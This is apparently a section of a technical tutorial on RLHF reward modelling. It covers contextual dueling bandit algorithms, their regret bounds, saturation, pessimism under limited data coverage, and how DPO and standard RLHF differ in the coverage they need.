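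People may find it much harder to compare responses to different prompts. They might have to decide, for example, whether "Canberra" is a better answer to a question about Australia's capital than a good analogy is to a child's question about the sky. One annotator might compare how close each response comes to the best possible answer, another how useful it is, and a third might just prefer the more interesting question. Written instructions could settle which standard to use, but the result would then depend on the instructions.

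Differences between prompts account for 26 per cent of the variation in the original HelpSteer ratings but almost none in HelpSteer2. The two datasets used different responses, raters and procedures, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not separate the effects of these differences. A developer could therefore reach quite different conclusions depending on which dataset the offsets came from.

### Reward models that neglect the prompt

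The offset does not affect the training loss. A reward model can also fail to learn an effect of the prompt that does matter, its effect on which response is better. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that most pairs of responses appear in the training data under only one prompt. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" appear only under the question about the capital, a reward model can fit the data by always scoring "Canberra" higher, even when the question is about the largest city and "Sydney" is correct.

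Length is a common cue of this kind. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes that people usually prefer more detailed responses, which are also longer. A reward model can therefore predict many choices from word count, without accounting for whether the prompt called for detail.

Mao and colleagues tested a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two of the datasets used to train it. When they replaced each prompt with others drawn at random, the gaps in reward between responses stayed centred near their original values. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question instead. They used a reward model to choose the best of 16 solutions to mathematics problems. On average, the chosen solutions were correct 66.5 per cent of the time with the question and 66.1 per cent without it, compared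 with 64.4 per cent when no reward model was used. But this reward model was trained to recognise correct solutions, not to predict choices between pairs, and a worked solution often restates much of the problem.

Other results seem to contradict these. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response under its own prompt and under four randomly chosen wrong ones. The right prompt gave the highest score in 88 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the reward model, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance, so these models' scores clearly depend on the prompt.

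The findings are compatible, because a wrong prompt can lower the scores of both responses by the same amount. If two responses about radiators are paired with a question about tax, a reward model may give both lower scores and still score the longer one higher by the same margin as under the original prompt. The drop appears when we compare scores across prompts but cancels when we compare the two responses. It's also unclear how large the gap between their scores should be when neither response answers the question. Random prompts are therefore a weak test of whether a preference is wrong, and prompts that should reverse the preference are a better one.

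Mao and colleagues created such prompts for training by adding a reversed copy of each comparison in half of a public dataset. In the copy, the other response won, and the prompt also asked for a response "as short as possible" if the original winner was longer, or for a long response if it was not. A reward model that used the instruction could learn from both versions, but a 1-billion-parameter model with ordinary training overfitted to length. It averaged 46.4 per cent on RewardBench, a benchmark of choices between two responses, compared with 52.0 per cent for the same model trained only on the original data.

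Their remedy starts by splitting the gap between two responses into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. The prompt-free part g is the number for which

average over prompts of σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b) − g) = ½.

In the plain-or-technical example, the plain response's reward is 2.20 higher on a child's prompt and 1.39 lower on a request for a definition. If both kinds of prompt are equally likely, its prompt-free advantage g is the average of the two, 0.41. The prompt-related part is +1.79 on the child's prompt and −1.79 on the definition. During training, the method updates the reward model on pairs where the winner's prompt-free advantage is small or negative, and saves the others for later. When the data included the reversed comparisons, this raised the RewardBench average from 46.4 to 51.6, almost the score from the original data alone.

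The method also helped on data that the researchers hadn't altered to contain a trap. With 300,000 ordinary comparisons and an 8-billion-parameter model, the RewardBench average rose from 72 to 82 per cent, while an earlier method for removing such cues reached 77. Mao and colleagues assume that the two parts can be added together, and they name this as the main limitation of the split. They use the split to choose training examples, but don't trust the prompt-related part enough to use it as a score.

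Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, tried to strengthen the link between reward and prompt directly. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response. When the reconstruction error is large, the response probably has little to do with the prompt. Including this error in reward-model training raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2 to 86.8 per cent.

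The decoder could tell a response from a rewritten version with the same facts but a different style 87.7 per cent of the time. But it did no better than chance at telling the responses that annotators chose from those they rejected. A measure of whether a response stays on topic can therefore supplement the preference data but can't replace them. The two can even conflict, because the decoder rates a refusal to answer a dangerous question as off-topic and a harmful answer as relevant. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the extra term off for any pair in which the decoder rates the chosen response as much less relevant than the rejected one.

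## How does a learner use comparisons on some prompts to act well on others?

Most prompts in a preference dataset appear only once or a few times, so a learner can't build a separate table of win probabilities for each one. Ten responses to a prompt make 45 pairs, and telling a 67–33 split from an even one takes about 35 comparisons per pair, or nearly 1,600 for a single prompt. If the learner instead gets one comparison per prompt and picks the winner, and the better response wins 73 per cent of duels, it will pick the worse response 27 per cent of the time. A million more prompts would not lower that rate. Separate tables also give the learner no information about prompts it has never seen.

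### Rewards built from shared features

To learn about one prompt from another, the learner has to assume that the two have something in common. The simplest assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

r(x, a) = θ · φ(x, a) = θ₁φ₁(x, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(x, a).

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) uses this form for prompts and responses. φ(x, a) is a list of d numbers that describe response a as an answer to prompt x. The learner can compute this list for any prompt, including a new one. It doesn't know the weights θ, but they are the same for every prompt, so every comparison is evidence about the same d weights.

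The features have to combine the prompt and the response. A feature of the prompt alone, such as "mentions a child", has the same value for both responses, so it cancels when they are compared, like the offset f(x). A feature of the response alone, such as "uses plain words", raises or lowers the reward by the same amount on every prompt. A feature such as "is written at the level of the reader named in the prompt" can raise the reward of a plain response to one prompt and a technical response to another.

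In a reward model built from a language model, the network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers (4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3). The final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If developers train only this final layer, the numbers are φ(x, a) and the weights are θ. Nobody assigns a meaning to each number, and a quality such as "suits a child" may be spread over hundreds of them. Developers usually train the rest of the network as well, which changes φ during training.

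### Fitting the weights

For a comparison of a with b on prompt x, let z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b) be the difference in features, and let o be 1 if a won and 0 if b won. The Bradley–Terry model gives a a win probability of σ(θ · z). The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ under which the observed results are most probable. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, find it by solving

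Σ (o − σ(θ · z)) z = 0,

where the sum runs over all past comparisons. At the solution, the number of wins that the model predicts matches the number observed, when both are weighted by each feature.

The learner also needs to know how far to trust the estimate. For this it keeps the matrix V = Σ z zᵀ, which adds up the feature differences of all past comparisons. The uncertainty about a new difference z is then proportional to

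w(z) = √(zᵀ V⁻¹ z).

This number is small if many past comparisons differed in the same features as the new pair, and large if few did.

In a simple example, each response has two features. The first is 1 if the response suits the reader named in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if the response includes a worked example and 0 if it doesn't. The learner has data on only one prompt, "Tell my seven-year-old what a prime number is." Annotators compared a plain response with a technical one 100 times, and the plain response won 88 times. Only the plain response suits the child, and neither includes a worked example, so every difference z is (1, 0). The equation becomes 88 − 100σ(θ₁) = 0, which gives θ₁ of about 2. The data contain no evidence about θ₂, so a small penalty on large weights sets it to 0.

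The matrix V has 100 in the first diagonal position and zeros elsewhere. It has no inverse, so the learner adds 1 to each diagonal entry, which gives 101 and 1. (Saha and Gopalan instead begin with random duels until the data cover every direction.)

The learner then receives a new prompt, "Define a prime number for a university algebra course," and can choose among four responses. Response A is the baseline in the table.

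| Response | Features | Estimated reward | Uncertainty about its gap to A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: technical, no example | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B: technical, with an example | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| C: plain, with an example | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D: plain, no example | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The learner has enough data to choose A over D. It predicts that A wins 88 per cent of the time, although no annotator has seen this prompt and the technical response lost most of its comparisons on the old one. It can't yet choose between A and B, which differ only in the second feature. No comparison has tested that feature, so another thousand like the first hundred wouldn't settle the choice. The uncertainty would fall from 1.0 to 0.2 with 24 comparisons, on any prompt, between a response that has an example and one that doesn't.

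The number of comparisons alone is therefore a poor measure of what the learner has learned. Suppose the plain response to the child's prompt had also been the only one with an example. All 100 differences would be (1, 1), and the learner could estimate that θ₁ + θ₂ is about 2 but not the value of each weight, so it could not tell whether A or C is better. The same problem occurs in real data when the more helpful responses are also the longer ones.

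### Choosing which two responses to show

A learner that always compared the response with the highest estimated reward against itself would never learn about other responses. Algorithms differ in how they choose a second response worth testing.

Saha and Gopalan's first algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair or MaxInP, starts by listing the responses that could still be the best. A response stays on the list if, for every rival, its estimated advantage plus the uncertainty is above zero. MaxInP then shows the two listed responses whose difference is most uncertain. In the example, C and D leave the list because they trail A by 2, which is more than the uncertainty, and MaxInP shows A and B. (The algorithm multiplies w by a constant to get a reliable confidence interval. The table uses 1 for simplicity.)

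*Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) introduces CoLSTIM, which chooses the two responses one after the other. For the first, it adds random noise to each estimated reward, with more noise where the uncertainty is greater, and takes the response with the highest total. The noise imitates an annotator's errors, so under the Bradley–Terry model it follows the Gumbel distribution. The second response is the one with the highest sum of estimated reward and uncertainty about its gap from the first. If A is chosen first, the second is B, with a sum of 3.0. Bengs and colleagues point out that the noise can be made almost zero without harming the guarantee. The first response is then the one with the highest estimated reward, and all the exploration comes from the choice of the second.

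Li and colleagues' algorithm, FGTS.CDB, uses Thompson sampling, which explores by drawing weights at random from those that are plausible given the data. It draws two sets of weights independently and shows the best response under each. In the example, both draws have a θ₁ near 2, but θ₂ is as likely to be positive as negative, so each draw picks A or B with equal probability. The algorithm therefore compares A with B in half the rounds and learns nothing in the other half, because it compares a response with itself.

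Earlier work on ordinary bandits had shown that plain Thompson sampling can have more regret than necessary in the worst case. Li and colleagues therefore add a "feel-good" term, which makes a draw more likely if its best response would have beaten, by a wide margin, the responses already shown. Their method, FGTS.CDB, also suits very large sets of responses better than the other two, because it only needs to search for the highest-scoring response. MaxInP has to list the promising responses, and CoLSTIM has to perturb every response separately.

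### What the regret bounds mean

MaxInP, CoLSTIM and FGTS.CDB all have regret bounds of order d√T for d features and T rounds, ignoring logarithms. Quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the bound on total regret, so the bound on average regret per round halves. Doubling the number of features doubles both bounds. The bounds do not depend on the number of different prompts, because the learner uses comparisons from all of them to estimate the same d weights.

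Saha and Gopalan's second algorithm, Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel or Sta'D, has regret of order √(dT log K), where K is the number of responses per prompt. MaxInP loses a factor of √d because it picks each duel after seeing the earlier results, so its records are not independent and its confidence intervals have to be wider. Sta'D avoids this by sorting the records into stages. For each prompt it goes through these steps:

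1. In stage s, it checks whether the uncertainty about every remaining pair is below 1/2ˢ.
2. If some pair is too uncertain, it shows that pair and files the result under stage s.
3. If no pair is, it drops the responses that trail the leader by more than 1/2ˢ and moves on to the next stage.
4. Once the uncertainty about every remaining pair is below 1/√T, it shows the leader and its toughest challenger.

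Within a stage, the choice of pairs does not depend on the results of earlier duels in that stage, so the results are independent and the intervals can be narrower.

Saha and Gopalan also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(dT). Their proof uses an ordinary linear bandit in which each response returns its reward plus a Gumbel error. A program plays two responses, observes both noisy rewards, and reports only which was larger to a dueling algorithm. These comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so a dueling algorithm with low regret would also give low regret on the ordinary bandit. The ordinary bandit has a lower bound of order √(dT), so the dueling bandit does too. Bengs and colleagues proved that the bound still holds if regret counts only the better of the two responses shown. It rises to d√T if each feature can be as large as 1 and the overall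 length of the feature vector is not limited.

For 10 features, 50 responses and 10,000 rounds, d√T is 1,000, √(dT log K) is about 625 and √(dT) is about 316. The differences are much larger for a language model. If the regret in a round is at most about 1, a bound of d√T guarantees nothing until T exceeds d², which is 16.8 million comparisons with 4,096 features. A bound of √(dT) becomes informative after about 4,000 comparisons. The number of possible texts has little effect on Sta'D's bound, because log K is only about 1,080 for 100-token responses with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. But Sta'D has to examine every pair of responses, which is impossible for so many texts.

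A bound is also a poor guide to which algorithm does best in an experiment. In Saha and Gopalan's simulations, with 50 responses and 10 features, their two algorithms, MaxInP and Sta'D, beat all the others, and MaxInP fell behind Sta'D only as the number of features grew. In Bengs and colleagues' simulations of the same size, CoLSTIM did best and MaxInP did only slightly better than choosing pairs at random. Bengs and colleagues had to choose MaxInP's settings themselves because the original ones were not reported, and used an approximate fit instead of the full maximum-likelihood estimate. The ranking of these algorithms may therefore depend on settings as much as on the method. The difference in speed is clearer, with CoLSTIM taking about 7 seconds to choose its pairs over a whole run and MaxInP about 160.

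### Bounds that depend on how noisy the duels are

All these bounds assume worst-case noise, although some comparisons are much noisier than others. If a response wins with probability p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 for a 99–1 match. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Di, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm, VACDB, whose regret is of order d√(Σσₜ²) + d, where σₜ² is the variance in round t. Over 10,000 rounds, the square root is 50 if every duel is even and about 10 if every duel is 99–1. If every result were certain, regret would be of order d however many rounds there were.

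The algorithm doesn't need to know the variances in advance. It sorts its records into layers, as Sta'D does, and gives less weight to pairs with very high uncertainty. The saving can't last if learning succeeds, because the learner then shows two responses with nearly equal rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those duels are close to coin tosses, so their variance is close to the maximum. The bound is therefore most useful for rounds in which the gap between the two rewards is still large.

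### Neural networks in place of fixed features

A linear model can't fit every reward function, however many comparisons it learns from. One of the test functions in *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives each option the reward 10(x · θ)², where x stands for the option's features. An option and its exact opposite then have the same reward, but any linear score gives them opposite signs.

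Verma and colleagues train a neural network on the comparisons instead. In each round, the first response is the one with the highest output. The second is either the one with the highest sum of output and uncertainty, as in CoLSTIM, or the best under a random draw. To measure the uncertainty, they use the network's gradient before training as the list of features for each response. The gradient lists how much a small change in each of the network's parameters would change its output. They then compute the matrix V as before, using these lists.

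The regret bound uses an effective dimension in place of d. This dimension depends on how many directions the comparisons vary in, and it can be much smaller than the number of parameters. Regret grows more slowly than T only if the effective dimension grows more slowly than √T.

The method allows curved rewards, but its proof holds only for networks so wide that training barely changes their features. One error term in the proof scales as T^(4/3)m^(−1/6), where T is the number of rounds and m is the network's width. The proof requires this term to fall to 1/T, so m must be of the order of T¹⁴, or 10⁴² for a thousand comparisons. Real networks are far narrower and learn new features as they train, which is much of the reason for using them. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the method works with an ordinary network. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*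 (2025) extends the approach to a learner that also chooses which prompts to label.

### Saturation

All the bounds so far also contain a factor that depends on how large the reward gaps can be. This factor reflects saturation, in which a nearly certain result reveals little about the gap. A small increase in the gap raises the win probability by that increase times the slope σ′(gap), which falls quickly as the gap grows. The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.5.

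| Reward gap | Better response wins | 1/σ′ | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 38 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 57 | 226 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2,983 | About 11,900 |

Even when the better response to one prompt is obvious, the right choice on another prompt may depend on the size of the reward gap between the first prompt's responses. Suppose correctness adds 8 to a response's reward and clarity adds 5. Annotators compare a correct response with a wrong one 100 times, and a clear response with a garbled one 100 times. The correct response wins each duel with a probability of 99.97 per cent and the clear one with a probability of 99.3 per cent, so about half the time the better response wins all 200 duels. Those results show that both qualities matter, but not which matters more. If a new prompt offers a choice between a correct, garbled response and a clear, wrong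 one, the learner has to guess. A direct comparison of those two has a gap of only 3, and the correct response wins it 95 per cent of the time, so a handful of duels would settle the question.

The older proofs treat every comparison as if it were as uninformative as the worst one possible. If rewards run from −B to B, the largest gap is 2B, and the proofs multiply regret by

1/σ′(2B) = 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B).

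The factor is 9.5 for B = 1 and 2,983 for B = 4, so a reward range four times as wide makes the bound more than 300 times as large. Zhang and colleagues note that the analyses of MaxInP, CoLSTIM, VACDB and FGTS.CDB all have this dependence on the worst case.

Gaps of 8 may be rare in people's choices. An annotator would have to pick the worse response less than once in 2,900 comparisons, and careless clicks are probably more common than that. If annotators pick the wrong response by accident once in 100 times, even the best response wins only 99 per cent of its duels, and the fitted Bradley–Terry gap is 4.6. That still leaves a factor of about 100. The theorems do not cover such accidents, because they assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly.

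### A greedy response and an optimistic rival

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, SI-CDB, avoids most of the damage by showing pairs in which both responses are likely to be good. It works with any class of reward functions, not just linear ones. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner finds the reward function r₁ that fits the past comparisons best, and takes as its first response a the one with the highest reward under r₁.
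2. It collects every reward function in the class that fits the past comparisons nearly as well as r₁.
3. From this set it picks a function r₂, together with a second response b, so as to make the score below as large as possible.
4. It shows a and b, and adds the result to its data.

The score for a response b and a candidate function r is

r₁(x, b) + 2[(r(x, b) − r(x, a)) − (r₁(x, b) − r₁(x, a))].

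The first part is b's estimated reward, so an obviously bad response is unlikely to be chosen. The part in brackets is the extra advantage over a that b would have if r were true instead of r₁. It is large when the data are consistent with b being better than it seems. For linear rewards with a standard confidence region, the score has the same form as CoLSTIM's score for its second response. In the prime-number example, the score again leads to a comparison of A with B.

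The weights in the score make the proof work. Suppose the true reward function is in the set from step 2. The learner could then have picked the truly best response a* together with the true reward function, so the pair it did pick must have at least as high a score. Also, a looks at least as good as a* under r₁. From these two facts it follows that

R ≤ e₁ + 2e₂,

where R is the regret of the round and e₁ and e₂ are the errors of r₁ and r₂ about the gap between a and b. Both errors concern the pair that the learner actually shows, so the result of the duel helps to reduce them.

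If both errors are at most 0.1, regret is at most 0.3. The gap between a and b can't be larger than the regret, so 1/σ′ is at most about 4.1, close to its minimum of 4. In such rounds the comparison is nearly as informative as a comparison can be, however wide the reward range is. In the remaining rounds, a function that fitted all the earlier comparisons is wrong by more than 0.1 about a new one. Each of these rounds narrows the set of functions that still fit, so their number grows only logarithmically with T, although it contains the exponential factor.

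For linear rewards, the regret is of order

d√(BT) + d²B²/σ′(2B)²,

ignoring logarithms. The first term, which dominates in the long run, no longer contains the exponential factor. An earlier algorithm for linear rewards, RCDB-S, had already achieved this with a leading term of dB^(3/2)√T. For B = 4, SI-CDB's leading term is a quarter of that, but the more important advance is that its proof covers non-linear rewards too.

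The second term still contains the exponential factor, now squared, and can dominate for a very long time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 10 features and B = 4, the first term is 20√T and the second is about 14 billion, so the first overtakes the second only after about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. A bound of the older form, (d/σ′(2B))√T, would be about 29,800√T, and SI-CDB's bound becomes smaller than that after about 230 billion comparisons. With B = 1, where saturation is mild, the first term of SI-CDB's bound overtakes the second after fewer than a million comparisons.

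These figures describe what the proof guarantees. The algorithm could do much better in practice, but Zhang and colleagues report no experiments that would show how much. Each round also requires an exact fit and a search over all responses and all plausible reward functions at once. The paper describes a version that uses gradient steps and needs less computation, but the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

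### When the true reward is outside the class

Every guarantee in this section assumes realizability, and the plain-or-technical example shows what can happen without it. If the learner's only feature is 1 for a plain response and 0 for a technical one, the fitted weight is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, because the plain response wins 55 per cent of all comparisons.

After 10,000 comparisons the standard error of this weight is 0.02. MaxInP would rule out the technical response as the best and stop showing it. Its regret would then reach about 1.39 million after a million rounds, while d√T is 1,000. The uncertainty w measures only how well the data determine the weight, so it would be small even though the weight is no use for choosing between the responses to a given prompt.

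The proof for SI-CDB fails at its first step in this situation, because the set of plausible reward functions can't contain the true one. The fitted weights also depend on the mix of prompts, as the blind learner's choice did. If the true reward were in the class, any sufficiently varied set of comparisons would eventually lead to the same weights.

The model in the example can fit both win rates exactly if we add a second feature, which is 1 for a plain response to a child's prompt and 0 otherwise. The weights are then −1.39 and 3.58. A developer who doesn't know which combination matters could include all of them, but 100 properties of prompts and 100 properties of responses make 10,000 combinations, and a bound of d√T then guarantees nothing until after 100 million comparisons. A neural network can learn useful combinations, but then φ changes during training, and a matrix V computed from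 the old features no longer describes what the learner has tested. If responses beat one another in a circle, no reward function fits, however many features it has, and the learner needs one of the methods that work without a reward.

The experiments hardly test this assumption. In the linear simulations, the researchers generated the features at random and drew each winner from the same kind of model that the algorithms fit. Bengs and colleagues gave CoLSTIM the wrong noise distribution, and it still did better than the other algorithms, but the reward remained linear. Saha and Gopalan tried three non-linear reward functions. They wrote that their usual way of estimating the weights "would no longer work" and replaced it with a Gaussian process, a flexible method for fitting curves. With this change, their rules for choosing pairs did best in almost all cases. This suggests that the rules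 are useful beyond linear rewards, but it doesn't show how much harm a wrong class would have done. Verma and colleagues also applied their neural method to choosing responses from a language model, which is closer to actual use.

A developer can check for a wrong class by comparing predicted and observed win rates separately for different kinds of prompt. In the plain-or-technical example, 50 comparisons on each kind of prompt would reveal the error, but only if the developer thought to divide the prompts that way.

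## Why can a reward model that predicts well still give a poor policy?

Algorithms such as MaxInP and SI-CDB can request comparisons for an uncertain response before relying on it. Developers often can't, because they must find a good policy from a fixed set of comparisons. In this setting, a reward model can predict annotators' choices accurately and still lead to a poor policy.

A reward model's accuracy can be high even if it misjudges the rare responses that a policy learns to give. Developers measure accuracy by holding back some of the collected pairs and checking how often the reward model gives the winner the higher score. Suppose 99 per cent of these pairs contain only ordinary responses, and the reward model ranks 80 per cent of them correctly. In the other 1 per cent, one response cites an invented source, and the reward model wrongly scores it higher every time. The model's overall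 accuracy is still 79.2 per cent, but a policy that always gives the highest-scored response will cite an invented source whenever it can.

Independent errors in the reward estimates can be enough to produce a poor policy. Suppose a well-tested response has a reward of 0, and ten rarely compared ones each have a reward of −1. If the estimates for those ten have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 2.1. A greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest estimate, will usually choose one of the worse responses.

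### What the error bound covers

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how far a developer can trust a reward model fitted to fixed data. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let θ be the true weights, θ̂ the maximum-likelihood estimate, and zᵢ the difference in features between the two responses in comparison i. With probability at least 1 − δ,

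√[(1/n) Σᵢ (θ̂ · zᵢ − θ · zᵢ)²] ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)],

apart from a small correction term. C is a constant, and γ is the slope of σ at the largest possible reward gap, so saturation weakens this bound too. The left-hand side is the typical error in the estimated gaps, averaged over the n pairs in the data. It shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it.

This average can be small even when the error for one pair is large. If the estimated gap is wrong by 2 for one pair in 10,000 and exact for the rest, the left-hand side is only 0.02. For a new pair with feature difference z, the possible error is proportional to the uncertainty w(z), which can also be large when the average error is small.

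### A quality that wins its only test

Zhu and colleagues prove that this can make a greedy policy perform badly, using an example with one prompt and four responses. As an illustration, suppose citing an invented source lowers a response's reward by 1 and including a worked example raises it by 0.1. Annotators compare responses A and B in all but one of the n comparisons, and responses B and C in the remaining one.

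| Response | True reward | Estimated reward if B beats C |
|---|---|---|
| A: invented source, worked example | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B: invented source, no example | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C: neither | 0 | 0 |
| D: worked example only | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The many comparisons of A with B show that worked examples help slightly, but they don't test the effect of invented sources, because both responses have one. Only the comparison of B with C does. C is better, but B has a 27 per cent chance of winning, perhaps because the annotator doesn't check the source. If B wins, the weight on invented sources that makes this result most probable is the largest the model allows, and would be infinite without a limit. The estimates in the table use the limit from Zhu and colleagues' proof, and assume that annotators' choices between A and B match the true probabilities.

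The greedy policy then gives A or B, which are both at least 1 worse than D, the best response. This happens often enough to make the policy's average shortfall at least 0.1. The theorem covers every n above 1, although one step of the published proof assumes more than 500 comparisons. The result is easy to check for n = 2, where B beats C 27 per cent of the time and the greedy policy then falls short by at least 1, so the average shortfall is at least 0.27.

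Collecting more comparisons of A with B would not correct the mistake, and testing on a held-out set made up almost entirely of such pairs would not reveal it.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

CoLSTIM adds uncertainty to the estimated reward, because a promising but untested response is worth comparing. With a fixed dataset, the learner cannot test such a response and discover its mistake, so Zhu and colleagues subtract the uncertainty instead, an approach known as pessimism. Their method collects all the weights consistent with the data, scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any of these weights would give it, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

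Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the method measures each response against a baseline. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the baseline. In this example, the baseline is C, n is 1,001, and the method subtracts twice the uncertainty from each estimate.

| Response | Estimated reward | Uncertainty about its gap to C | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
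| A | 1.46 | 1.00 | −0.54 |
| B | 1.36 | 1.00 | −0.64 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The pessimistic policy chooses D, although no annotator has ever compared it with anything, because the comparisons of A with B give information about the only feature in which D differs from C. With less data the policy might choose C instead, but this would lower the reward by only 0.1.

The proof that pessimism works has three steps:

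1. If the true weights are among those consistent with the data, the chosen policy is at least as good as its pessimistic estimate.
2. That estimate is at least as high as the pessimistic estimate for the best policy, because the method chose the policy with the highest one.
3. The chosen policy can therefore fall short of the best policy by no more than the amount by which the method underestimates the best policy.

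The data therefore only have to cover the features of the best policy. Large errors about other policies do no harm, because the method lowers its estimates of their value. The shortfall is of order √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that measures how well the data cover the best policy. Zhu and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Xiong and colleagues extended pessimism to the objective with a KL penalty and described two versions. The first averages a policy's features over all prompts before computing a single uncertainty. With a suitable baseline, its policy does at least as well as a chosen reference policy, even if coverage is poor. The second subtracts the uncertainty from each response's reward separately, which gives a looser bound but lets developers use the adjusted rewards in ordinary reinforcement-learning software. A reliable uncertainty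 is hard to compute for a neural network, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable there.

### Covering one policy or all of them

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage without using features. They assume that both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy π₀, and define the coverage coefficient of a policy π as

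C(π) = the average of π(a | x)/π₀(a | x) over prompts x and responses a from π.

A high coefficient means poor coverage. The coefficient is 1 for π₀ itself, 2 for a policy that always gives a response π₀ gives half the time, and 1,000 for one that always gives a response π₀ gives once in a thousand times.

The coefficient C(π) limits how much the reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. If the typical error in the estimated gaps is 0.05 on pairs from π₀, the average error in the gaps between π's responses and π₀'s is at most 0.05 × √C(π). For a coefficient of 100, this bound is 0.5.

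Single-policy coverage means that C(π) is modest for one good policy, while all-policy coverage means that it is modest for every policy in the class. A greedy method generally needs all-policy coverage, because any poorly covered policy might mistakenly receive the highest estimated reward. A good pessimistic method needs only single-policy coverage, and to get within ε of π it needs a number of comparisons proportional to C(π)/ε². Since C(π₀) is 1, such a method is also unlikely to make the model much worse than it was before training.

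Huang and colleagues proved that single-policy coverage is not enough for general preferences, which need not come from a reward, when the goal is a von Neumann winner. A von Neumann winner must win at least half the time against every other policy, and the data may contain little information about some of them.

### When the mix of prompts changes

Coverage concerns pairs of prompts and responses. If nearly all the technical responses in a dataset answered children's questions, even thousands of them may not show whether a technical response suits a request for a definition.

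In the plain-or-technical example, suppose a developer collects 100 comparisons, 99 on a child's prompts and one on a request for a definition. The plain response wins on a definition 20 per cent of the time, so in one dataset out of five the learner will wrongly learn that definitions should be plain. If the mix of prompts stays the same, this mistake lowers the reward model's accuracy only from 89.9 to 89.3 per cent and the policy's average reward per response by only about 0.014.

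Now suppose the developer sells the model to a university, and half the prompts become requests for definitions. Annotators would still make the same choice as before on any given prompt, but the reward model's accuracy is now 55 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a correct reward model, and the policy loses 0.69 per response.

The coverage coefficient reflects the change if it is calculated over prompt–response pairs. It is then the ratio of how often each pair occurs in use to how often it occurs in the data, averaged over use. If π₀ gives both kinds of response equally often, the policy that always gives the better kind has a coefficient of 2 under the original mix. After the change, the ratio is about 1 for plain answers to children and 100 for technical definitions, so the coefficient is 50.5, and the developer would need about 25 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.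 Zhu and colleagues' algorithm takes the mix of prompts as an input, so a developer who knows what users will ask can at least calculate the penalties for the new mix without collecting more labels.

Results for language models suggest that the effect of preference training varies with the prompts. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct on the public preference dataset UltraFeedback and tested it on other sets of prompts. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, rose from 26.0 to 28.4 per cent. But its score on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations marked out of 10, fell from 8.10 to 7.75, with a larger drop in the second turn than in the first. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also fell, from 74.9 to 73.6 per cent.

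These results are only weak evidence about shifts in prompts, because the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring. A controlled test would train on two datasets that differ only in their mix of prompts and compare the resulting policies on the same prompts with the same judge.

### Fitting a reward model first or using DPO

Song and colleagues show that standard RLHF and DPO, which skips the reward model, need different data coverage even when both start from the same fixed comparisons and aim at the same KL-penalised objective.

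Suppose π₀ gives responses a and b half the time each and never gives c. If a's reward is 1 higher than b's and β is 1, the best policy gives a 73 per cent of the time and b 27 per cent. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities in each pair, and c appears in no pair. A policy that gives a 7.3 per cent of the time, b 2.7 per cent and c 90 per cent therefore has the same loss, whatever c contains.

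Song and colleagues proved that DPO can fail even if its implicit rewards are almost exactly right for the responses that π₀ gives. If the trained policy leaves any probability on c, its KL divergence from π₀ is infinite. Their guarantee for DPO requires global coverage, meaning that no policy gives any response more than C times as often as π₀ does. A real language model gives every text some probability, so C is finite, but it is at least the number of possible texts. For 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that number is about 10⁴⁷⁰. The bound on the policy's shortfall is proportional to C, so it guarantees nothing in practice.

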